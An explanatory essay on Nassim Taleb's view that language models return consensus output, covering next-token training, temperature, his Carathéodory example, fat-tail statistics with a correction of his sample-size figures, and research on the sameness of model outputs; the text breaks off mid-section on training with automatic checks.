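# Nassim Nicholas Taleb on language models, consensus and fat tails

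## What Taleb says language models do

Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a Lebanese-American essayist and former options trader who writes about probability, especially rare events with large consequences. His best-known books are *Fooled by Randomness* and *The Black Swan*, and Bloomberg introduces him as the scientific advisor at Universa Investments, a firm that buys protection against market crashes. Since 2023 he has also commented on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. He says they return the consensus, meaning whatever people most often say or whatever seems most sensible given what they already know. He thinks discovery and profit come from the exceptions, so a machine that returns the consensus leads away from both.

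Taleb's technical work concerns fat tails, a property of quantities whose rare, very large values dominate totals and averages. When an interviewer suggested that his view of AI was an application of that work, he disagreed.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this a thousand or so times to write an essay.

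The probabilities come from training. A developer collects a huge body of text and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to give a little more probability to the tokens that came next in the text. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. The penalty is near zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

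This choice of penalty matters for Taleb's argument because it pushes a model to reproduce the frequencies in the text, including those of uncommon continuations. Suppose one opening turns up many times, and word A follows it 60% of the time, word B 30% and word C 10%. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities are exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

For most openings, though, there is no frequency to look up. The physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram explains why in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, an essay from the Wolfram Institute. English has about 40,000 reasonably common words, which makes 1.6 billion possible pairs and some 60 trillion possible triples. A crawl of the web holds perhaps a few hundred billion words, and digitised books another hundred billion. Possible fragments of 20 words outnumber the particles in the universe. No table of counts could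 cover them, so the model has to estimate probabilities for sequences that nobody has written. Wolfram compares this to predicting how long a cannonball takes to fall from each floor of a tower. One can time the fall from every floor and keep a list, or time it from a few floors and fit a curve to estimate the rest. He says ChatGPT's curve has 175 billion adjustable numbers.

The program that draws the tokens also has a setting, temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In the 60/30/10 case, a temperature of 1 changes nothing, 0.5 gives roughly 78/20/2, and 2 gives roughly 47/33/19. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token. Wolfram shows with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that text generated at zero soon becomes confused and repetitive.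 He reports that about 0.8 works best for essays and says there is no theory behind the number.

After this process a model continues text, which isn't the same as answering a question, so developers put it through post-training. They usually start by training it on good answers that people have written. Then people compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the developers fit a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They adjust the language model so that answers the second model scores highly become more probable. In mathematics and programming, a computer can judge the answers instead by checking the final result or running the code, and training makes the token sequences that led to a pass more probable. The model's probabilities then no longer estimate what a person would write next, because training has shifted them towards what raters liked and what passed the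 checks.

### The consensus argument

Taleb gave his fullest statement on language models in *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, episode 158 of the Australian Joseph Walker's podcast, released on September 20, 2024. He said the subject had been vague to him until his friend Wolfram sent him the blog post on ChatGPT and he then read the book.

The debt is visible in the vocabulary. The Wolfram Institute essay describes ChatGPT as always trying to produce a "reasonable continuation" of the text so far. Taleb's version is that a language model works at "reflecting what makes sense", probabilistically. He was talking, and he didn't number his steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

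1. A language model returns what is probable given the text that already exists.
2. What is probable in that sense is what already makes sense to people.
3. Value in business, books, science and trading comes from what other people have not thought of.
4. So a language model works in the opposite direction from discovery.

The second step depends on what "reasonable" means. Wolfram defines it as what one might expect someone to write after seeing billions of web pages. The next line of a horoscope can be reasonable in that sense and still make no sense. Taleb needs the stronger meaning, "sensible", and switches to it without saying so. His account also covers only the first stage of training. He told Walker nothing about post-training, where the target is no longer the text that people happened to write.

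The third step comes from his old job trading options. An option is a contract that lets its holder buy or sell something later at a price fixed now, and it costs more when many people want it. Taleb repeated an adage from Universa that a trader who can give a reason for buying an option should not buy it, because everyone else will have thought of the same reason. He said the same of starting a company. If the business makes sense, somebody else has already thought of it and many people have tried it, though he granted that there may be "some pockets here and there". This is a strong point about competition, but it applies less well to science, which Walker had asked about. A trade stops making money once everyone has seen it, but a sensible experiment that nobody has run yet still yields a result.

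Taleb also described the mechanism as "probability matching", which fits the first step rather awkwardly. Earlier in the interview he had defended probability matching in people and animals. If one outcome comes up 60% of the time and another 40%, the textbook advice is to bet on the first every time, whereas a matcher splits the bets 60/40. Taleb answered with the example of a gambler betting on ten horses. Under a Kelly-type model (a rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows fastest in the long run), the gambler should divide the stake in proportion to each horse's chance of winning. Similarly, a language model that matched probabilities perfectly would produce a 10% continuation one time in ten, so its output would include minority opinions at minority rates. Most of its answers would then match the consensus, but any single answer might depart from it.

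### The diplomat at Berlin

As evidence, Taleb described a trick question he had asked ChatGPT. He asked whom a man named Carathéodory had represented at the Congress of Berlin, where the European powers met in the summer of 1878 to revise the peace terms after a war between Russia and the Ottoman Empire. By his account to Walker, ChatGPT answered that Carathéodory was the foreign minister of Greece, when he had actually represented the other side, the Ottomans. Taleb said this happened because ChatGPT, unlike a search engine, doesn't retrieve facts but works from how things occur together, and a Greek name occurs together with Greece.

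Taleb had first published the example in a May 2023 post. According to Benzinga's *Nassim Nicholas Taleb Exposes ChatGPT's Achilles Heel*, the post's screenshot showed ChatGPT calling Carathéodory Pasha "a representative of Greece", a slightly smaller error than the one Taleb later remembered. He went further in the post than in the interview, writing that ChatGPT "likes the obvious" and misses the ironies of history "BY CONSTRUCTION".

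The historical record supports Taleb on the main point. Deutsche Biographie's *Carathéodory, Alexander Pascha* lists Alexander Carathéodory as the leader of the Ottoman delegation at the Congress of Berlin. He came from the Phanariots, Greek families of Constantinople who had long served the sultans as diplomats and officials. Greece did not sign the resulting treaty.

The details that Taleb added are less reliable. He told Walker that the Ottomans had fought Greece and its allies in the war, but their main enemy was Russia. In his post he called Carathéodory the Ottoman foreign minister, an office Carathéodory took up only in December 1878, about five months after the congress closed. In the interview he also wrongly called the diplomat the father of the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory. MacTutor's *Constantin Carathéodory* gives the father as Stephanos Carathéodory, another Ottoman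 diplomat, who had served at the legation in Berlin and went to Brussels as ambassador in 1875.

The slip is minor, and Taleb sounded unsure of the first names as he made it. Still, it's the same sort of mistake as ChatGPT's, because people also fill gaps by association. Two men share a rare surname, an employer and a connection with Berlin in the 1870s, and one of them has a famous son, so the other is mistaken for the father.

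The wrong answer is one reply from one chatbot in 2023, to a question Taleb picked to catch it out. It fits the first two steps of his argument, since the chatbot gave the likelier association instead of the true one. It can't establish that this happens "by construction", which would require that a model of this design never gets such questions right. It is also hardly evidence about discovery. The identity of the Ottoman delegate is in reference books, so a model that answered correctly would be doing a better job of reflecting existing text, which Taleb regards as the reverse of research. Getting an odd fact wrong is a different failure from not finding a new one, but he treats the first as an example of the second.

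### Bell curves and lucky mistakes

Walker began the exchange on language models by saying that people had remarked that the models had produced no original scientific insights. He suggested that this was perhaps because the models are "fundamentally Gaussian". The Gaussian distribution is the bell curve, in which most values are close to the average and extreme ones are extremely rare. Taleb has spent much of his career attacking its use in finance, and most of the conversation up to then had been about that. But he answered, "No, no, that's not the reason," and gave the consensus argument instead.

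So the mathematics of fat tails is not among his premises here, and whatever support it might lend to his view of AI is support that he did not claim. He didn't say why he rejected the Gaussian explanation. One possible reason is in the Wolfram Institute essay. Ranked from likeliest to least likely, the candidates for the next word in its GPT-2 example fall off in probability roughly as 1/n, where n is the rank. That is a power law, a far slower decline than the bell curve's. (It doesn't make a language model fat-tailed in Taleb's sense either. His work deals with quantities such as losses or war deaths, and a word has no size.)

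Taleb also thought the models might do more than his slogans suggest. He told Walker that they "may actually produce insight" because the randomness in how they write could one day lead to a valuable mistake. He said they merely reflect what is out there only so long as they don't make mistakes. He then wondered about a modified ChatGPT that would tell its users only what makes no sense, and thought that this "would hit one day". He never called discovery by a language model impossible, but he objects that discovery isn't what they are ordinarily designed to do.

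It's unclear how much he concedes here. Any source of nonsense eventually produces a hit, but someone then has to pick it out from the misses, and Taleb doesn't say who or what would do this. The concession is very small if people have to read all the output. But if a computer can sort it with little effort, as it can with a program that either passes its tests or fails them, then a machine that makes many varied mistakes starts to look like a decent research tool, and the fourth step of the argument is in doubt.

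### Danger, errors and self-taught doctors

Shortly before this, Walker had asked whether AI calls for precaution. Taleb defends what he calls the non-naive precautionary principle, which restricts engineering whose effects are irreversible, highly uncertain and able to multiply. He applies it to the release of genetically modified organisms into nature but exempts nuclear power, because a small reactor exploding in California would not affect Bogotá. He said AI didn't worry him because a robot could not climb stairs and people can shut a computer down. Walker objected that the first big step would be software that automates AI research, after which problems like robotics would become much easier. "Okay, then let's see if it can do that," Taleb replied. He said that if it could, that would be the time to worry and impose constraints, since nobody can constrain research ahead of time. He doubts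 that these systems can make discoveries and doesn't worry about their dangers for the same reason, which is his low estimate of what they could do by themselves.

His shorter comments are more practical. In February 2024, seven months before the interview, he argued that ChatGPT is only as good as its user's knowledge of the subject. CryptoPolitan's *Nassim Nicholas Taleb Critiques ChatGPT’s Reliability for Expert Tasks* paraphrases him as saying that it makes errors only experts or "connoisseurs" can spot. The replies that Benzinga collected in its Spanish edition were split. A programmer said that going back and forth with the chatbot was better than working alone, while someone whose mistakes carry legal penalties didn't want language models used for the job at all. Both may be right, since a programmer can see when code doesn't run, but finding a wrong date in a legal brief requires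 checking it.

By August 2025 he had found a use for the technology in education. In a post that MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reproduced on its site, he wrote that even if AI could not yet replace doctors, it might replace medical school, particularly for people who teach themselves. He added that it remained "more educational than operational". This is consistent with his argument about consensus, because the consensus is most of what a beginner in medicine needs to learn. It is harder to reconcile with his complaint of the year before, because a self-taught student is not a connoisseur and so, by Taleb's own account, would be the least likely to notice errors in what the model taught about anatomy.

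## Fat tails and how much data an average needs

Taleb kept his mathematical work on averages apart from his views on AI. An average calculated from data is an estimate of the true average, and it usually improves as more data comes in. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) collects papers and commentary on quantities for which it improves so slowly that an ordinary amount of data gives a poor estimate.

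### Height and wealth

Human height has thin tails. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, they are most likely both about 2.05 metres tall, because finding two very tall people is much more likely than finding one giant. On a bell curve, the probability of two values in a row beyond three standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) is about 1.8 in a million, while the probability of one value beyond six is about one in a billion.

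By contrast, if two random people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split gives nearly all of it to one of them. Taleb suggests $35,999,000 and $1,000. He calls the world of height Mediocristan, where no single observation can move the average of a large sample much, and the world of wealth Extremistan, where one observation can outweigh all the others.

Large deviations in a fat-tailed quantity are rare, contrary to what people often assume, but they are enormous. More of the values lie near the middle than in a bell curve, which has 68% of its values within one standard deviation of the mean. Taleb puts the figure for things like financial markets at between 75% and 95%.

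The standard model of a fat tail is the power law:

P(X > x) ≈ Lx^(−α)

The left side is the probability that the quantity X exceeds a large value x. L is roughly constant far out in the tail, and α is the tail exponent. In Taleb's illustration, one person in 250 has more than $2 million, one in 1,000 has more than $4 million and one in 4,000 has more than $8 million. Each doubling of the threshold divides the number of people by four, so α is 2, because 2² = 4. On a bell curve, the divisor would grow quickly with each doubling.

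A lower α means a fatter tail. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average of a sample doesn't settle on a value as more data are added. When α is between 1 and 2, the distribution has a mean but an infinite variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The "80/20" rule, under which 20% of the people own 80% of the land, corresponds to α = log 5 / log 4, or about 1.16.

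### Why the speed matters

Most trust in averages rests on the law of large numbers. If independent observations come from a distribution with a finite mean, their average approaches that mean as the number of observations, n, goes to infinity. This is true of the 80/20 case too, but the theorem doesn't specify how many observations it takes to get close. When the variance is finite, the typical error of the average eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times the data halves it. When the variance is infinite, the error shrinks more slowly.

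Taleb calls the behaviour of large but finite samples preasymptotics, and he thinks statisticians neglect it. He complains that a statistics encyclopedia of some 9,500 pages didn't discuss what happens if the sample never gets near the limit. His complaint is a little unfair, since the Berry–Esseen theorem of the 1940s bounds the distance between a finite average and the bell curve. However, the theorem requires the average of the cubed deviations to be finite, which rules out power laws with α of 3 or less, the ones he cares about most.

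### The shadow mean

In the 80/20 case, a sample tends to miss the rare, large values that raise the mean. A simple Pareto distribution follows a power law all the way down to some minimum value. Its mean is α/(α − 1) times that minimum, or 7.25 times when α is 1.16. About 90% of values are below the mean (Taleb says 92%).

The top fraction q of the population holds a share q^((α−1)/α) of the total. For q = 0.2, that share is the familiar 80%. For q = 0.001, it is 39%, so values large enough to turn up only once in a thousand draws account for 39% of the mean. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and its average will then typically be only about 60% of the true mean. A sample with one unusually large value can overshoot the true mean by just as much. A milder distribution can do something similar. In a paper on pandemics, Taleb describes a lognormal, a distribution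 whose logarithm follows a bell curve, with 85% of observations below the mean and half below 13% of the mean.

His remedy is to estimate the tail exponent and calculate the mean from that. He calls the result the shadow mean, because it includes events that the process can produce but hasn't yet. In his view, even a complete list of past wars needs the same treatment, because it is only a sample of what the process behind wars can produce.

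This helps, but the estimated mean is still imprecise. With 1,000 observations from the 80/20 distribution, the standard error of the estimated α is about 0.04. An estimate of 1.12 puts the mean at 9.3 times the minimum, and an estimate of 1.20 puts it at 6 times. The method also assumes that the power law continues beyond the largest value observed, which no one can check from the data.

### Kappa

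To put a number on how slowly an average settles, chapter 8 of the book introduces kappa (κ). It measures spread by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean, because the variance is infinite in many of the cases that Taleb wants to compare. Let M(n) be the mean absolute deviation of the sum of n independent values. Then κ is the number that makes this true:

M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2−κ))

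For a bell curve, the sum of n values has √n times the spread of one value, so κ is 0. If κ were 1, the spread of the sum would grow in proportion to n. The average, which is the sum divided by n, would then be no more accurate than a single value, however much data was collected.

Distributions with the same tail exponent α can have different values of κ. The Student T, a bell-shaped distribution with power-law tails, has a κ of 0.19 for 30 observations when α = 3. A Pareto with the same α has a κ of 0.32, because it has a tail on only one side and no bell-shaped middle. Taleb treats anything above 0.15 as a warning that calculations based on the bell curve are unreliable. He puts the S&P 500 share index at around 0.2 and single stocks between 0.3 and 0.7. For the Student T and the Pareto, κ falls very slowly as observations accumulate.

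The arithmetic is simplest for stable distributions, a family whose members keep their shape when independent copies are added. The bell curve is the member with α = 2. Adding n copies stretches the distribution by a factor of n^(1/α), which makes κ equal to 2 − α. For α = 1.16, κ is 0.84. The average is the sum divided by n, so its error shrinks as n^(1/α − 1), or about n^(−0.138).

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(1/0.138), or about 150 times the data, compared with 4 times for a bell curve. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 18 million times the data, compared with 100 times for a bell curve. The exponent 0.138 is the same (α − 1)/α that appears in the wealth shares above. The error in the average shrinks only as fast as the part of the total that the sample is likely to have missed.

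### Checking the sample sizes

Chapter 8 also turns kappa into sample sizes. Taleb asks how many observations of a fat-tailed quantity give an average as reliable as one from 30 bell-curve observations. He answers 120 for a Student T with α = 3 and 543 for a Pareto with α = 3. For the 80/20 case he says it takes over 10^9 more observations than the bell curve. The figures come from a shortcut, n^(1/(1−κ)), where n is the number of bell-curve observations to be matched. But the shortcut doesn't follow from his definition of kappa, as a reader can check in three steps:

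1. The error of an average is M(n)/n. By the definition, that equals M(1) × n^(−(1−κ)/(2−κ)).
2. For the bell curve κ is 0, so the error with 30 observations is M(1)/√30.
3. Give both distributions the same M(1), as Taleb does, and set the two errors equal. The number of observations needed is 30^((2−κ)/(2(1−κ))).

Replacing the 2 − κ in the first step with 2 gives the shortcut. This makes no difference for a bell curve but a very large difference when κ is close to 1.

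| Case | Taleb's figure | From his definition |
|---|---|---|
| Student T, α = 3 | 120 | about 45 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 543 | about 60 |
| 80/20 | over 10^9 more than the bell curve | about 226,000 (stable, α = 1.16) |

The book also has an exact formula for the Student T's M(n), which gives 44. The Pareto figure is rougher because κ changes with the sample size. The book's κ for 30 observations gives 68, and its κ for 100 gives 58. For the last row, Taleb takes 80/20 to mean an α of about 1.14, which would raise the answer to about a million. A true Pareto needs somewhat more data than a stable distribution with the same α, but at 1.16 it still needs hundreds of thousands of observations, far fewer than a billion.

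A second check doesn't use kappa. A mean absolute deviation can't exceed the standard deviation. A Student T with α = 3 has a variance of 3, so the mean absolute deviation of an average of n observations is at most √3/√n. The distribution's own mean absolute deviation is 1.10, which makes the target 1.10/√30. The bound falls below that target once n reaches 75, so the minimum can't be 120. By the same reasoning, the Pareto needs at most 114 observations, not 543.

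The shortcut and the sample sizes are already in the paper version of the chapter, Taleb (2018), *How Much Data Do You Need?*, which the *International Journal of Forecasting* published as Taleb (2019). There seems to be no erratum or published comment on the point, and the book's September 2025 version still has the same figures.

Elsewhere the book gives 10^11 observations for the 80/20 case. It uses the right exponent there, but compares distributions with the same scale parameter instead of the same mean absolute deviation. The fat-tailed quantity therefore starts out more spread out, and the extra data also has to make up for that. At α = 1.5, the book's table has 567 observations, where equal mean absolute deviations would give 164.

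Much of Taleb's warning still holds in the 80/20 case. Matching the accuracy of 30 bell-curve observations takes about 226,000, or roughly 7,500 times as many. The gap widens with the accuracy required, so matching 1,000 bell-curve observations would take about 75 billion. At α = 3 the extra data needed is modest and the ratio levels off. However large the sample, the Student T needs about 1.6 times as much data as the bell curve, and the Pareto about 2.4 times. Taleb uses his figures of 120 and 543 to argue that finite variance is a poor guide to how fat-tailed a quantity is. The corrected figures make it a better guide than he allows, at least for estimating a mean, although the ratio becomes large again as α falls towards 2.

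Estimating the variance is much harder, because squaring a quantity halves its tail exponent. If a variable has α = 3, its squares have α = 1.5 and fall in the slow class. Fourth powers, which indicate how stable the variance is, are worse still. In 56 years of S&P 500 data, Taleb found that a single day supplied 79% of the sum of fourth powers. For silver, a single day supplied 94% over 46 years. He would expect about 0.8% for a bell curve. This evidence doesn't depend on the shortcut, and it is a good reason to distrust risk measures built on variance.

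### Machine learning in the book

A short appendix to the book, "Machine Learning Considerations", compares neural networks with options. A call option (an option to buy) ends up worth S − K if the market price S is above the agreed price K, and nothing otherwise. Plotted against S, the payoff is flat up to K and then rises in a straight line. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that many neural networks apply inside each artificial neuron, has the same shape.

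Earlier networks generally used sigmoids, S-shaped curves that level off at both ends. Any finite sum of sigmoids levels off too, so a network built from them predicts nearly the same value for everything far beyond its training data. A sum of ReLUs can keep rising or falling in a straight line. Taleb says this is why researchers found that ReLUs handle extreme values outside the training sample better.

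Taleb is approving here, and the appendix doesn't discuss language models. The advantage is also limited, because a straight line can continue in the wrong direction, and its slope depends on which extreme values the training data happened to contain. A language model's last step converts its scores into probabilities between 0 and 1, so its output is bounded whichever function the neurons use.

### From slow averages to consensus output

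Kappa describes the average of a quantity with no practical ceiling, such as wealth or war deaths. A language model instead estimates the probability of each token in a finite vocabulary. That probability is the average of a value that is 1 when the token comes next and 0 when it doesn't. Because the value never exceeds 1 and its variance never exceeds 1/4, the average settles at the bell-curve rate. If an opening occurs 10,000 times and word C follows it 10% of the time, the observed frequency will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points. Taleb makes this distinction in his glossary, where he writes that estimated probabilities converge in a way that doesn't depend on the distribution, and that this concerns "probabilities of course, not moments" (averages of a quantity or of its powers).

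A language model can still be inaccurate because of two problems that kappa doesn't measure: most openings never recur, and even a small error is large relative to the probability of a rare token.

Fat tails are also hard to connect to consensus output because slow convergence makes averages unstable. Two researchers with separate samples of 80/20 data can get very different answers, whereas Taleb complains that language models keep giving the same sensible answer. Samples and models can both miss exceptions, but for different reasons. A sample gives too low an average when it happens not to include the richest people, while a model can have an odd idea in its training text and still seldom produce it. Taleb was therefore right to turn down the "Gaussian" explanation that Walker offered him.

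Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, do try to connect the two subjects. They start from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's training penalty falls as developers add data, parameters or computing power. The penalty falls as a power of each resource, with published exponents of 0.095 for data, 0.075 for parameters and 0.05 for computing power. Rounding these up to 0.1, they calculate that cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times the resources. The same reduction would take 100 times as many samples when estimating an average by ordinary random sampling. They conclude that enlarging the models can't make them reliable enough for science.

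Coveney and Succi attribute the small exponents to fat tails. A neural network turns bell-curve inputs into outputs that no longer follow a bell curve, and without this it could learn very little. In complex systems, fluctuations that don't follow a bell curve often have fat tails, and estimating a fat-tailed quantity to a given accuracy takes far more data. Coveney and Succi therefore call small exponents the "smoking gun" of such non-bell-curve fluctuations. They warn that errors could accumulate, particularly in models trained on text generated by other models.

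The result resembles Taleb's arithmetic, in that the error in the average of a stable distribution with α = 1.11 would also shrink as n^(−0.1). But small exponents can have other causes, and the paper contains an example. When a computer solves an equation on a grid of points, the error shrinks as a power of the number of points, and that power gets smaller as the number of dimensions grows. With a standard method in 20 dimensions, the power is exactly 0.1, although the calculation involves no randomness and therefore no fat tails.

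Coveney and Succi concede that a distribution can depart from the bell curve without having fat tails. In their worked example the outputs lie between −1 and 1, which makes a fat tail impossible, and they say that ReLU-type functions seem to protect against long tails. They don't measure a tail exponent in any language model. They also concede that the training penalty is not the same thing as error, which weakens their calculation more than they suggest. Because text is partly unpredictable, the penalty can't fall to zero. For three words with frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, a model with exactly the right probabilities has no error left to remove, but its average penalty is still 0.90, using natural logarithms, and no amount of data could cut that to a tenth.

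The forecast is also narrower than the paper's title. It is about making language models bigger, and Coveney and Succi leave out "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. They even suggest letting a language model invent freely while other software evaluates its proposals, which is close to the useful mistakes Taleb imagined.

The paper's best example of consensus output has no obvious connection with fat tails. Coveney and Succi report that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all answered 27 when asked for a random number between 1 and 50. That range is bounded, so there were no extreme values for the models to miss.

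## Does a language model return the average?

People can easily stretch Taleb's criticism that language models produce consensus output into the looser claim that they return the average. "Average" could mean several things here, and the evidence differs for each.

A language model's probabilities roughly average the habits of the people who wrote its training text, but its output is a draw from those probabilities. Answers in words have no arithmetic mean. For example, nothing lies halfway between comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief, so a user gets one comparison or the other.

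"Average" can also mean the most common answer, which a model could well give every time, or it can mean mediocre quality. These two often differ. The most common answer to 7 × 8, for example, is 56, and nobody can improve on it. Finally, people may mean that everyone who asks for something gets the same answer, however good it is. For example, a thousand people could all receive the same brilliant business plan.

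Regression to the mean is a different statistical effect, which occurs when people measure something twice and luck affects both results. If test scores have the same spread at two sittings and a correlation of 0.5, pupils who scored 20 points above the average the first time will average about 10 points above it the second time. Their ability hasn't changed, but some of them were lucky the first time. The same thing happens when somebody selects from a language model's output. A user who keeps the best of fifty poems and asks for one more should expect a worse one.

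### Rare answers and temperature

A model that matches the probabilities in its training text gives rare answers as often as they appear there, so it takes a further step to narrow its output to the consensus. Suppose a question has four possible answers, which people give 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time.

A low temperature (T) can narrow the range of a model's outputs. At T = 0.5, the formula p^(1/T) squares each token's probability, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Many developers also use a cut-off called top-p, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability such as 90% and discards the rest.

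| Setting | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| T = 0.5 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.9 | 44% | 33% | 22% | 0% |

The effect compounds because the program applies these settings to every token. Suppose an odd idea needs five unlikely choices in a row, each the 10% option. The model writes it once in 100,000 attempts at a temperature of 1, and once in 24 million at 0.5.

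### Raters like what they know

Post-training on human preferences can narrow the output even when the temperature stays at 1. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this to the raters, who tend to like familiar text. They took a public dataset in which people had scored answers for correctness and overall helpfulness, and picked out 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness scores. Then they used a base model, which hasn't gone through post-training, to measure how probable each answer was. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, and this held with two different base models.

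Correctness is only part of what makes an answer helpful, though. Clear writing may make an answer both more useful and more predictable, so this apparent preference for typical answers could partly be a preference for clear ones.

The paper also works out what such a taste does to a model. Let p be an answer's probability in the base model, w the weight that raters give to typicality, and β the strength of the penalty that developers use to keep the trained model close to the base model. After ideal training, the probability of an answer is proportional to

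p^(1 + w/β) × e^(quality/β)

Among equally good answers, the second factor is the same for all and drops out, leaving the temperature formula with T = 1/(1 + w/β). If w equals β, the temperature is 0.5, and the probabilities of the four answers in the table become 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%, even though the temperature setting hasn't changed. So where many answers are equally good, as with jokes or stories, a mild preference for the familiar is enough to determine which one users see.

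*Verbalized Sampling* gives the example of a model that is asked five times for a joke about coffee and each time says that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. The paper proposes asking for five jokes along with their probabilities instead. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how much answers differ in meaning, this kind of request raised diversity from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes and from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, which suggests that post-training makes unusual answers less likely without deleting them.

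The gain may not come from the stated probabilities. Asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 58.8, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the technique no better than asking for all the answers at once. Either way, a user can get rarer answers by changing the request, which counts against Taleb's claim that ChatGPT misses them because of how it is built.

Further training does not always narrow the range of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the dataset, answers can vary more than the text the model is supposed to imitate. Developers can also train for variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys methods that keep good but rare answers in the training data or reward novelty directly.

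### Does everyone get the same answer?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots and sampled 50 answers to each from every model they tested. Their main results cover 25 models. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts with nearly the same meaning have a similarity close to 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen produced identical mottos for a page about success and wealth.

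Jiang and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0, which they regard as close to the most random setting that still gives coherent text. But they also set top-p to 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens. When they repeated the test at a temperature of 2.0 with a different cut-off, 61.2% of pairs still exceeded 0.8.

Two answers can exceed that 0.8 even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two or three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the raw scores suggest.

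Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. However, people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often they would make it in response to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot with paid volunteers, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

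Other studies compare models with people. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. One test asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork. Individually, the models did as well as the people or better, but their answers were far more alike than the people's, even when the comparison included only one model from each developer. Instructing the models to be more creative helped slightly.

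In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues used a simpler test on a much larger scale. The test asks for ten words as unrelated to each other as possible, and a program scores how far apart their meanings are. Several models, including GPT-4, beat the average of 100,000 people. Yet 70% of GPT-4's lists contained the word "microscope", and a later version, GPT-4-turbo, put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists. The most common word among the people was "car", at 1.4%. GPT-4's lists were therefore better than average in quality but hardly varied, so it matters to distinguish mediocrity from sameness.

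The top half, top quarter and top tenth of the human responses all had higher averages than any model. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, report the same pattern across a wider set of studies, with models usually beating the average person and losing to the best. The comparison in the ten-word test favours the people, though, because Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues chose the top groups by their scores on the same test, while each model's figure averages all of its responses. Some of those people had a lucky list and would do less well on a second attempt (regression to the mean). A fairer test would pick the best people in one round and compare them with the models in another.

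Language models' answers seem to be growing more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and measured the distance between answers from different developers' models. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on everyday open-ended requests. Their conclusion that the models are becoming less creative goes too far, because answers can grow more alike while each of them gets better. They also compared whole lists of uses at once, so part of the change could come from models formatting their lists similarly.

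### Good chess from weak players

A language model trained on the chess games of mediocre players can play better than they do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models to predict the next character in game records from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models were given neither the rules nor a board. At a temperature close to zero, models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

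They managed this because the players' mistakes differed. Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, and the rest split evenly between six blunders. A model that copies them at a temperature of 1 blunders 60% of the time, as they do. At a temperature near zero, it always picks the most common move, which is the best one. This is like having the players vote on every move, which produces better play than most of them manage alone. The paper proves that, in its simplified setting, a model can't outperform the best player at a temperature of 1, because its expected result is then the average of the players' results.

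So a low temperature, which makes a model favour the consensus, can also make it better than the people it learned from, but only if they make different mistakes. If 60% of the players fall into the same trap, the model will fall into it every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that this was because those players' moves varied less. They also say that removing errors isn't evidence of novel solutions. The result is therefore evidence against the charge of mediocrity, but not against Taleb's claim about discovery.

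### Training on answers a computer can check

Training with automatic checks challenges that claim more strongly, because a program rewards correct attempts whether or not they are typical. If 90% of attempts use a standard method that fails and 10% use an odd one that works, training shifts the model towards the odd method until the model usually uses it.

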